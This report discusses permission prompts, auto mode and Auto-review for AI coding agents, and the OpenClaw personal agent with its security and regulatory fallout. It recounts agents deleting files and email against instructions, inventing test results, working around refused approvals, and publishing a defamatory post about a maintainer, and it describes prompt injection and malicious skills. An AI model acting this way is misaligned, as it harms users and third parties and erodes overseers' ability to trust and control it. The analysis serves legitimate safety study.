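An approval prompt is only useful if the user can tell what the command will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever the script contains. A careful user would have to read the script before answering.

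According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 15 seconds each, 200 prompts would take a developer 50 minutes a day, mostly spent approving harmless commands.

Anthropic found that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent if 97 per cent of the commands were fine. Anthropic contrasts it with the plans that Claude Code can present before it starts work. Users reject 39 per cent of those, so they evidently read them. But the two rates don't measure the same kind of attention, because a user may reject a safe plan if they would prefer a different design, and few people have a preferred way to list the contents of a folder.

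In June 2026 about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were very broad. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, allows practically anything. About 62 per cent of users had bypassed permissions at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed.

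### The case for YOLO mode

In June 2025 the developer Armin Ronacher said in a video talk that he ran Claude Code with the switch that lets it act without asking, and that this made him much more productive. Simon Willison wrote in *Agentic Coding* that he had not been brave enough to try it, but would now do so inside a container, which separates a program from the rest of the computer.

In October he gave a talk to Claude Code enthusiasts in San Francisco, which he published as *Living dangerously with Claude*. The audience cheered the first half, in which he argued that people should always use the switch, but not the second, in which he argued that they should never use it.

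Willison's case for the switch was that it "genuinely feels like a completely different product". Without approval prompts, the user can leave the agent to work instead of watching it and approving something every few steps. He had finished three projects this way in the previous 48 hours. In one, he asked Claude to get a newly released text-recognition model running on an unusual computer, which took 40 minutes and three further messages while he had breakfast and worked on other things. He called all three projects "side quests", driven by curiosity and not a priority for him. For people like him, part of the benefit is that the agent does work nobody would otherwise have done. Agent loops such as Ralph also need to run without approval prompts, since a loop that stops for approval overnight makes no progress until the user returns.

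Willison objected to letting coding agents act without asking because of prompt injection, a term he coined for attacks that hide instructions in text the model reads, such as a web page or a file. The danger is greatest when an agent can read private data, takes in text from strangers, and can send information out. An attacker whose text reaches such an agent may be able to make it send them the private data. His solution was to run the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can touch and which websites it can contact, preferably on somebody else's computer. He considered file access easy to control and network access much harder.

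### Rehberger's objection

Johann Rehberger, who published a new prompt injection report every day in August 2025, argued that December that the AI industry was repeating what Diane Vaughan had called the normalization of deviance. According to Willison's (2025) summary of the essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, companies treat a model's output as reliable, although models don't consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker is interfering. Companies let that output trigger consequential actions, and because nothing goes wrong most of the time, checks seem less and less necessary, until some organizations skip human oversight entirely. They "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

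YOLO mode fits this argument better than most hobbyist practices because there was a written rule for users to drift away from. Anthropic said people should not skip permissions outside isolated environments. A year without incidents is also weaker evidence of safety for coding agents than it was for NASA, because the agents face attackers. Hot gas damaged the shuttle's O-rings whether or not anyone was looking for a weakness, but criminals may ignore coding agents until enough people with valuable data are using them.

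Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people with around 750 sessions. Anthropic describes this as a steady accumulation of trust, but the heavier users may have been more willing to take risks from the beginning. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February was averaging about five a day.

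Anthropic believes that experienced users supervise differently. They interrupted Claude in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for newer users, which suggests that they were watching and stepping in when necessary. But they interrupted mostly for practical reasons, most often to correct Claude or supply missing technical information, and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much. An interruption also comes after the agent has started, so it can't prevent the damage if the agent's first action is to delete a folder.

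Neither this data nor the 25 per cent figure shows how many people were breaking the rule. Someone who skips permissions inside a container is doing what Anthropic and Willison recommend, and Anthropic hasn't published how many of these sessions ran in isolation.

### Damage to people's files

Zhong and colleagues, at two American universities and Microsoft Research, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. Of these reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage.

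In one accident, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", but an unquoted tilde in a command means the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that instead. Another agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks, 44 per cent involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39 per cent deleting them, and 17 per cent leaking secrets such as passwords. In 42 per cent, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on.

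Where the reports gave enough detail, the damage was at least partly permanent in 40 per cent of cases. In 68 per cent of cases the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11 per cent it made false statements about what had happened, for example by inventing test results. A user who has left an agent alone therefore can't rely on the agent's own account to find out what went wrong.

The researchers list automatic approval as a cause in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28 per cent. That is close to the share of Claude Code sessions that began with prompts bypassed, but the similarity doesn't show that turning off the prompts makes little difference. The two figures cover different products and periods, and people with backups may not bother to report a deletion. The collection shows what kinds of damage occur but not how often. In 31 reports, the approval prompt gave the user too little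 information, so keeping the prompts on didn't always help.

People also sometimes turn off protections that get in their way. One user of Cursor, another coding tool, turned off its deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

Zhong and colleagues built a system in which the agent works on a provisional copy of the file system and the user reviews the changes at the end. They gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes stayed provisional, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. Users review results instead of commands, and results are easier to judge. Rejecting changes can't undo a password leak, so the system still asks before the agent reads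 sensitive files.

Attackers can use unattended agents too. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) reports that intruders ran an open-source agent in YOLO mode inside the ministry's network, though the investigators found no evidence that the files it listed had left the network. Better approval prompts would not have prevented this, because the intruders would have been the ones answering them.

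### What OpenAI's Codex does

OpenAI's Codex never relied on permission prompts as heavily as Claude Code did. By default, it works in a sandbox where it can edit the project's files and run commands, and it asks before going outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access is off unless the user enables it, and Codex always asks before using a connected tool for an action the tool labels as destructive. "Full access" mode removes both the sandbox and the prompts.

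Even this smaller number of prompts annoyed people. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI users switching to full access out of frustration, or approving commands they didn't understand. Inside the company, a sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with the option `--yolo`, a hobbyists' joke that the official tool had adopted.

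In April 2026 OpenAI added Auto-review, an automated reviewer that answers Codex's requests in place of the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 Codex actions inside the company. Codex carried out 9,280 within the sandbox and asked to go outside it for the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of these requests and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user had three decisions to make instead of 720. The researchers warn that testers had misled the reviewer into approving requests it should have refused, and that it doesn't guarantee security.

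In OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, the user was still the default reviewer. By the end of August, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), OpenAI had removed an older option called "full-auto" and made the sandbox stricter, so that Codex blocked access to a file if it couldn't work out whether the rules allowed it. But OpenAI had also retired the setting with the most prompts, under which Codex asked before running any command not on a trusted list, and full access remained available.

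### Auto mode, from preview to default

Anthropic had released its own alternative a month before OpenAI. In auto mode, an automated check replaces the permission prompt, letting most actions run and blocking those it classifies as too risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode on 24 March as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. It described the mode as a safer alternative to `--dangerously-skip-permissions` but still recommended using it in an isolated environment.

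In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts and that auto mode's check had missed 17 per cent of a small set of real actions in which Claude had overstepped. The check was a large improvement for people who had been skipping permissions, but Anthropic called it "arguably a regression" for those who had been carefully reviewing every action.

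Auto mode, a feature for people who were ignoring a safety warning, became generally available in Claude Code on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the individual and Team plans, though users who had already chosen another default could keep it. Enterprise customers still had to turn it on, which gave their administrators time to review the change. On 22 October, seven months after the feature was introduced, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, including for millions of people who might never have seen such a warning.

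Many users of those other apps aren't programmers, and Anthropic notes that the safety data it published in August is specific to Claude Code. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but a user can't take back an email that an agent has sent to the wrong customer.

### The study of 1,053 testers

The main evidence for the new default is a study that Anthropic commissioned from a research vendor. The vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and Anthropic recorded what auto mode did with the same commands.

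| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89 per cent, a difference far too large to be chance. Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers caught only six of them (lower left corner). If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they should have caught about 16, so the commands that got past auto mode were probably harder for people too. With reviewers like these, requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

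Tiredness explains only part of the testers' performance. Even early in a session, they blocked only about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands, and this fell to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's blocking rate didn't change.

One possible reason is that the testers had nothing to lose. The project wasn't theirs, and people are likely to be more careful with their own work. A tester who noticed a command to wipe a database might also have assumed, correctly, that the study's designers had made sure it wouldn't work. But the testers knew that someone was watching, which usually makes people more careful, and real users see the same kinds of prompts for months, not for a single session. It is hard to say how far these effects cancel out.

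The study also compares auto mode with the way people habitually review prompts, and it had no group who read every command before approving it. Such programmers might do much better than 13.6 per cent, but they would have to catch about eight in nine harmful commands to match auto mode. The study's figures don't cover harmless commands, so a check that blocked everything would score 100 per cent despite being useless. The result therefore has to be read alongside separate evidence that auto mode lets ordinary work continue.

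Anthropic paid for the study and published it in the announcement of the product it supports, which is a reason for someone else to repeat it with people working on projects they care about. Nothing here suggests that the counts are wrong, and the gap is 75 percentage points, so auto mode would still be ahead even if the study were quite biased.

### Real sessions and real attackers

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allowed it to use their data, and had a model grade how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode.

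This evidence is more realistic than the testers' study, but it is weaker in other ways. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have had different habits or given it different tasks. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. About six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would then have involved serious harm, and auto mode would no longer look safer. These flagging rates are invented. Anthropic didn't publish the real ones or the number of sessions it examined.

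Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection by running 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, compared with 5.83 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test. Only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against the same Claude models with permissions bypassed and no added safeguards, so nearly all of the resistance in this test came from the models rather than from auto mode.

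*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode's preview version on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than the 17 per cent Anthropic had reported. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that two weeks after auto mode became the default, Rehberger claimed an attack on it that worked 80 per cent of the time. A skilled attacker who keeps adjusting one method is a harder test than a fixed list of 72 scenarios, and probably a more realistic one for a company with something worth stealing.

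Willison's opinion shifted over the year. In March, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, he was unconvinced by AI-based protections because they can give different answers to the same question, and he wanted a sandbox with fixed rules. By August he accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve actions all day. But Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, noted that auto mode had still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation. He had predicted that coding agents would have their own Challenger disaster in 2026, though he said he would dearly like to be wrong.

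### Filtering or normalizing?

Users' habits clearly influenced Anthropic's decision. The company named the skip switch in its first announcement of auto mode, and it cited how people treated prompts when it changed the default. But this was not a transfer of a hobbyist invention, because the users were customers working with Anthropic's own switch, and many were professional programmers. OpenAI and Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want agents that could work for hours without stopping. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25 per cent more code changes for review, although people who adopt a new tool early may be more productive anyway.

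For people who used to run Claude Code in YOLO mode, auto mode still lets the agent work alone but adds a check on its actions, and Anthropic's figures suggest that this prevents a good deal of harm. For everyone else, the new default makes it normal for an agent to act without asking. Until August 2026, users had to turn this behavior on, usually after seeing a warning, whereas now they have to change the setting if they want to approve each action.

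Anthropic's justification is much better than the reasoning Rehberger criticized. The company built a safeguard and tested it against the old one, rather than arguing that people had skipped prompts for a year without a disaster. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The comparison changed, however. In March Anthropic compared auto mode with two groups, people who skipped prompts and people who read them, and conceded that it might be worse for the second. In August it asked whether auto mode was as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". By then the average user had largely stopped reading them, so the standard had fallen before Anthropic measured auto mode against it. NASA's reviewers similarly judged new damage by what they had already accepted. The difference is that careful review of hundreds of prompts a day may never have been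 realistic, in which case the protection Anthropic gave up was mostly theoretical.

A company could also ask users for approval less often and about more important things. OpenAI's sandbox reduced approval requests to about 7 per cent of actions even before Auto-review. Users' willingness to reject plans suggests that they pay attention when a question is rare and they understand it. Neither company has published a test of how many dangerous commands people would catch under those conditions.

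## OpenClaw, the labs and the regulators, 2025–2026

A coding agent that acts without asking permission mostly endangers a programmer's own files. In November 2025 Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had earlier founded a software company, released a program that gave a similar agent access to its owner's email, calendar and chat accounts and kept it running all day. He called it his "playground project" and renamed it several times before settling on OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. By early March the project had 247,000 stars on GitHub.

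### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw is not a model. It is ordinary code that people install on their own computer and connect to a model such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models. Its central program, the gateway, runs continuously and links the model to messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal. Suppose the user sends a message asking it to move a dentist's appointment:

1. The gateway passes the message to the model, along with text files that describe the agent's personality and record what it should remember.
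2. The model chooses an action, such as opening the calendar, and the program carries it out with the user's own logins.
3. The result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action, until it writes a reply that the gateway sends to the user's phone.
4. The agent saves anything worth keeping to its memory files.

Users can also schedule tasks, and a timer runs the agent at regular intervals so it can check for tasks without waiting for a new message.

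Add-ons called skills extend what the agent can do. Each skill combines a tool with instructions for using it, and the agent chooses which to use by reading their descriptions. People share skills on a site called ClawHub. *VeriGrey* (2026), a paper on testing agents for weaknesses, reports that anyone could upload a skill and that the second most downloaded one let agents find and add more skills by themselves.

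Most of OpenClaw's parts already existed. Agent loops were years old, and it relied on the labs' models for the difficult work. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* announced that ChatGPT could use its own computer to carry out tasks and consult the user's calendar. Simo's *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* described Pulse, an OpenAI feature linked to email and calendar that offered help before the user asked. Anthropic had introduced the skill format in October.

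OpenClaw's personality file, SOUL.md, also draws on a lab's work. *What Makes an AI, Itself?*, a page on the SOUL.md website credited to Steinberger's agent, traces the idea to December 2025, when researchers found that Claude could partly reconstruct a document, nicknamed the "soul document", that Anthropic had used to train Claude's values.

Steinberger combined these parts in one agent that ran on the user's machine, answered in apps people already had open, and had few built-in limits. No major lab sold anything quite like it at the time. He was a lead user in von Hippel's sense because he built the assistant he wanted for himself. He gave it away under a licence that lets anyone copy it.

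### What security researchers found

The broad access that made OpenClaw useful also made mistakes and attacks more serious. One of the project's maintainers warned that it was too dangerous for people who didn't know how to use a command line.

Security firms scanned huge numbers of internet addresses for the response that OpenClaw's control page gives, looking for installations that strangers could reach. Censys counted 21,639 on 31 January 2026, and SecurityScorecard's count passed 135,000 in February. SecurityScorecard classed only about a third of the exposed installations as vulnerable to remote takeover, though ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), a machine-written summary of a blog post, describes all 135,000 that way. Scans can count one installation twice if its address changes.

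*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker obtain the key to a user's gateway by getting the user to click a malicious link. The user's browser sent the key to the attacker, so the attack worked even if the gateway accepted connections only from the same computer. The developers fixed the flaw at the end of January, but users had to update to be protected.

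ClawHub gave attackers a more direct route. Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills on the site and classed 341, or 12 per cent, as malicious. Nearly all of these seemed to come from a single campaign. A typical malicious skill looked like a useful tool but came with instructions to install a "required" program. On a Mac, that program was Atomic, which steals passwords. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites Trend Micro research on skills that also spread Atomic.

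Other skills leaked credentials through carelessness. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a report by the security firm Snyk on more than 280 skills that exposed passwords or personal data. Some contained instructions to put a secret key into the agent's conversation with the model, where the key could end up in a log. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) cites an audit that found vulnerabilities in about 26 per cent of community-made skills. This doesn't conflict with Koi's 12 per cent, because the audit covered agent skills in general and a vulnerability doesn't prove that the skill's author meant harm.

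At least one theft has also been reported. In February the firm Hudson Rock found that password-stealing software had copied a user's OpenClaw files, including the key to the gateway. The software took any file whose name suggested a secret, without targeting OpenClaw in particular, and OpenClaw kept several such files in one place.

After Koi's findings, OpenClaw began scanning uploaded skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. This should catch known malicious programs, but a skill can also do harm through instructions in plain English, which are harder to detect. *Taming OpenClaw* adds that users could turn off the program's signature checks and sandbox.

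The best-known accident, which involved no attacker, happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm with her before acting on her inbox, but it began deleting her email anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on. She explained that her inbox had filled the context window, and that OpenClaw's summary of the earlier conversation had left out her instruction. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted files from her Mac, but her own account is about email. A rule that exists only in the conversation can be lost this way, whereas a check in separate software would still have applied.

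### The agent that attacked a volunteer

These risks fall mainly on the person who installs OpenClaw. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting library Matplotlib, had not installed it. In February 2026 he turned down a small code change from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun because the project required a human to be involved in each contribution.

The agent then looked up his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice against AI and of protecting his own status. The post mixed real details of his contributions with motives the agent had made up. The agent later posted an apology.

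Its anonymous operator came forward and said he had supervised it very little and had not told it to attack anyone. The personality file he released was combative, telling the agent to have strong opinions and not to back down. Nobody outside can confirm his account, and he had an obvious reason to play down his part, but either way he gave this agent a blog and left it alone.

The damage was limited because Shambaugh could explain publicly what had happened and many readers took his side. But most safeguards proposed for OpenClaw would not have helped him. A sandbox protects the owner's files, and scanning the agent's skills protects the owner's passwords. The agent needed no special access to publish this post because its operator had already permitted it to post.

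### Moltbook

Moltbook is a forum for AI agents, most of them running OpenClaw, that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. People could read the forum, but only agents were supposed to post. Posts about consciousness and about the agents' owners drew a lot of attention. At first the site had no way to check that an agent had written a post, and reporters got in by posing as agents. In February Moltbook added a test meant to keep humans out.

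Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of how agents behave among themselves. It was also a security risk, since agents with access to their owners' accounts were reading text from strangers. 404 Media reported that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Meta bought Moltbook and hired its founders in March, six months before launching its own personal agent.

### The hire that people call an acquisition

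Anthropic's first known contact with OpenClaw was a trademark complaint about its original name, Clawdbot, which sounds like Claude. Steinberger renamed the program Moltbot on 27 January, then OpenClaw three days later because he didn't like Moltbot. The complaint shows that Anthropic had noticed the program, but not that its engineers were studying it.

On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hires OpenClaw founder Peter Steinberger in push toward autonomous agents* (2026) reports that several large AI companies had courted him for weeks. *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as wanting to build "an agent that even my mum can use", which he said would require access to the newest models and more thought about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Steinberger would drive the company's next generation of personal agents.

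Steinberger's and Altman's statements describe a hire, although many accounts call this an acquisition. Steinberger wrote that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and "stay open and independent". Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quotes Altman's promise that OpenAI would continue to support it there. Particle.news' *OpenAI Hires OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger* notes that nobody disclosed financial terms. Some kind of payment is therefore possible, but there is no known sale of the project.

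Some users nicknamed the program "ClosedClaw" and asked who would control the foundation, according to Kilo's *OpenClaw founder to OpenAI...now what?* MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI* confirms that OpenAI was already a sponsor, and a foundation may hesitate to upset a company that funds it. The licence gives users some protection, because they can copy the code and continue the project without the foundation.

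### Did Anthropic copy OpenClaw and then shut it out?

In March 2026 Anthropic released several features similar to OpenClaw's. Dispatch let people send tasks from a phone to Claude on their desktop computer. Claude Code Channels connected a running session to Telegram or Discord. Claude could also run scheduled tasks. On 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting customers use their Claude subscriptions to power OpenClaw and similar outside agents.

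Steinberger complained that Anthropic had first copied popular features into its closed product and then locked out open source. The copying claim is plausible because Anthropic released Channels within two months of OpenClaw's surge in popularity, and Channels used two of the same messaging apps. But Anthropic has not credited OpenClaw, and it had been building agents since 2024. Its customers also had an obvious reason to check on long-running tasks from a phone. Under this report's tests, Channels is at best a probable transfer.

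The second half is partly right. Anthropic's April restriction did come after the March features it may have copied, but it had begun enforcing the policy earlier. In January it blocked other outside tools that posed as Claude Code to use subscriptions, and in February it clarified that subscription logins were only for its own products. So Anthropic didn't create the rule in April to protect those features. OpenClaw's users could still use Claude, but they had to pay for what they used.

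Anthropic cited capacity as the reason. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said the company hadn't designed subscriptions for the way outside agents use them and was giving priority to customers of its own products and API. Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit and discounts on extra usage.

An always-on agent is expensive to serve. By a rough calculation, an agent that wakes every half hour and sends the model 100,000 tokens each time, at $5 per million, costs 50 cents per wake-up, or $720 over 30 days. Anthropic's most expensive individual plan cost $200 a month. Caching makes repeated text about 90 per cent cheaper, but it may not help here because cached text normally expires after five minutes.

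This justifies limiting how much subscribers use, but not necessarily which software they use. Someone who leaves Claude Code in a loop overnight can also run up large costs, and a token cap would treat that person and an OpenClaw user alike. Anthropic could reply that it can tune its own software to use the cache well. But the rule also steered people towards Anthropic's own agent. Steinberger had an interest in the dispute too, since he worked for OpenAI, which let its subscribers use OpenClaw.

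### From OpenClaw to Muse and Dots

Other companies built directly on the open code. In March Nvidia announced NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw inside a sandbox with rules about what the agent may access. Chinese companies including Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on OpenClaw, and developers adapted it to Chinese models and messaging apps. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was internally testing ClawPilot, a desktop based on OpenClaw.

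Meta changed its position in a similar way. A headline linked from Slashdot's *OpenClaw 2.0 Is Here, Ushering In the Era of 'Multiplayer' AI Coding* (2026) reported that security fears led Meta and other AI firms to restrict OpenClaw in February. Later, Gizmodo's *Meta Reportedly Building OpenClaw-Like Agent Called ‘Hatch’* passed on a report that Meta was making a consumer version, partly because the original was too complicated for most people.

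Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September. Users soon noticed that some of its files had the same names as OpenClaw's and that its SOUL.md had the same content. Nat Friedman, head of product at Meta's superintelligence lab, then acknowledged that OpenClaw had "heavily inspired" Muse. He said Meta had built Muse from scratch but kept the file names and SOUL.md because it thought Steinberger "got those things exactly right", according to ClawBeat's *Meta admits Muse's likeness to OpenClaw isn't a coincidence* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report. Begeek's *Meta ne le cache plus* (2026) also reports the admission and Meta's claim to have written its own code.

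Meta's adoption of OpenClaw's design is a full transfer from a hobbyist project to a frontier lab. The hobbyist version came first, a senior executive confirmed the connection, and the two share identical files, which coincidence can't explain. Part of the design began at another lab, since the idea for SOUL.md came from the document Anthropic wrote for Claude. Steinberger turned that idea into a file any user could edit, and Meta put the file into a product that people downloaded more than 900,000 times in its first week, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's Muse Is Better at Surveilling Than Helping Me* (2026).

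OpenAI employs OpenClaw's creator, but the evidence that it copied his design is weaker. On 29 September it launched Dots, always-on agents that work from their own cloud computers, learn their owners' preferences and look for useful work without being asked (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). OpenAI had been moving in this direction before it hired him, with ChatGPT agent and Pulse. Another step was Workspace Agents, which run on a schedule for businesses and answer requests in Slack (Neowin, *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT*). Reece (2026), in *Muse’s mission*, argues that OpenAI had shipped all the pieces months before Muse but had hidden them behind a poorly chosen label, "Work".

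Dots also seem to rely less on OpenClaw's particular design than Muse does. ClawBeat's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (2026) contrasts their use of connected services, such as calendars and Slack, with OpenClaw's text files for memory and personality. Steinberger probably influenced Dots, because OpenAI hired him to work on personal agents, but nobody has shown which parts came from him.

### What the companies changed

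The companies kept the idea of an always-available agent with access to its owner's accounts, but changed where it runs and what it may do by default.

| | OpenClaw in early 2026 | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | The user's own machine | A separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud | Its own cloud computer, and the user's laptop with permission |
| Who checks its actions | Whatever the user has set up | Sentinel, a separate system | Auto-review, and a monitor that can stop the agent |
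| Work nobody asked for | Can use the access it already has | Lower-risk tasks the user has authorized | Connected apps are read-only |
| Add-ons and connections | Anyone can upload a skill | Permissions for each service, task or period | More than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins |

Sentinel addresses the weakness behind Yue's lost emails. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or requests the user's approval, so the rule doesn't depend on Muse retaining an instruction. Axios reports that Meta's executives worried people would approve frequent requests by reflex, so Meta designed Sentinel to request approval only for more sensitive actions. Users of coding agents had already fallen into that habit quickly. Heer (2026) notes in *Muse Is What Meta Means by ‘Personal Superintelligence’* that purchases still need manual confirmation.

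eChai Ventures' *Founder Notes AI* explains two further protections. Muse never holds the user's real login credentials. It gets stand-ins, which Sentinel replaces with the real ones only when a request leaves the machine, so a malicious web page can't trick Muse into revealing a password it doesn't have. Approval requests also appear in the app instead of the conversation, which makes it harder for text that Muse is reading to imitate one. An attacker could still try to get Muse to misuse access it legitimately has, and Meta acknowledges that "Muse isn't immune to attack".

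OpenAI's read-only rule limits the damage an agent can do when it starts work on its own. The agent can read an email and draft an invoice, but it can't send anything until its owner gives it the task. One early tester's agent found that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for approval. OpenClaw users who wanted this limit had to set it up themselves.

Running the agent in the cloud keeps it away from the user's own files but puts more of the user's personal data on the company's computers. OpenClaw stores its memory on the user's machine, although the relevant parts still go to whichever company runs the model. Meta can use people's queries to its models unless they opt out, and Muse keeps a memory document that users can edit but not fully disable. In September, Meta said it hoped to release a version before the end of the year that wouldn't let the company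 see users' data.

With these changes, the companies filtered the practice by accepting it with new limits, and they also normalized part of it. In February Meta was restricting a program that could read a person's email and act on it, and by September it was advertising one to the public. Sentinel is a better reason for changing course than a few months without a disaster would be, and there had been several accidents. But Meta and OpenAI haven't published figures on how often their agents cause harm, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the new defaults are.

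The foundation released OpenClaw 2.0 on 30 August, after nearly seven weeks without an update. The release included work by 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project, according to 爱范儿's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026). In *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, Franzen (2026) lists additions including stronger sandboxing, role-based permissions, approval controls and auditing, and sees them as an attempt to win business customers. The Register pointed out that the sandbox was still off by default and that the program stored passwords unencrypted. Setup had also become easier for beginners, who are the least likely to know they should turn the sandbox on.

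In early December 2026, OpenClaw is still an active open-source project. An October release added full backups (OpenClaw, *v2026.10.1*, 2026). But public interest peaked in March, and people can now get a similar agent without installing anything. At launch, OpenAI offered Dots to Pro and Business Premium subscribers, while Muse was free for most uses.

### What regulators did

Regulators responded to OpenClaw within weeks, mostly with warnings. China's industry ministry issued a security notice in February. In March, Chinese authorities restricted government agencies, state-owned companies and banks from running OpenClaw on office computers, citing the risk of leaked or deleted data. Meanwhile, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced support for businesses that built on it.

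These policies conflict less than they appear to, because the national restriction protected the state's own data and did not apply to most private users, while the local governments wanted jobs and investment. The restriction may also have affected state employees' use of commercial services based on OpenClaw, but it did not stop companies such as Tencent from offering those services to everyone else.

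The Dutch data protection authority warned people and organizations in February not to use OpenClaw on systems that hold sensitive information, and compared agents like it to a Trojan horse. The warning was advisory, and the authority didn't fine anyone or order changes to the program.

European authorities would have found it hard to do much more. European data protection law mainly places duties on whoever decides why and how to process personal data. For OpenClaw, that is usually the person or business running it, not the volunteers who wrote the code. The law also largely exempts people who handle data for purely personal purposes. Meta and OpenAI, by contrast, operate the computers that run Muse and Dots, so regulators can question, audit or fine them. But Meta initially offered Muse only in the United States, so European authorities had no local launch to examine.

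No regulator is known to have taken comparable public action against Muse or Dots. The known official measures targeted the hobbyist tool, or OpenClaw software in general, although the companies' versions may reach far more people and are easier to regulate.

Other businesses have also set limits on the companies' agents. Heer writes that using Muse to shop on Amazon breaks Amazon's terms of service, and Meta and Amazon were in a standoff over it by late September. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. The same rules apply to someone running OpenClaw at home, but a website can probably recognize traffic from Meta's data centres more easily than traffic from a home computer.

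## How the law treats open-weight models and those who modify them

The EU AI Act puts few duties on hobbyists. Its duties for models fall on the "provider", normally the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market, and seldom on someone who modifies the model afterwards. European data protection law similarly puts few duties on the volunteers who write OpenClaw.

### What the original developer must do

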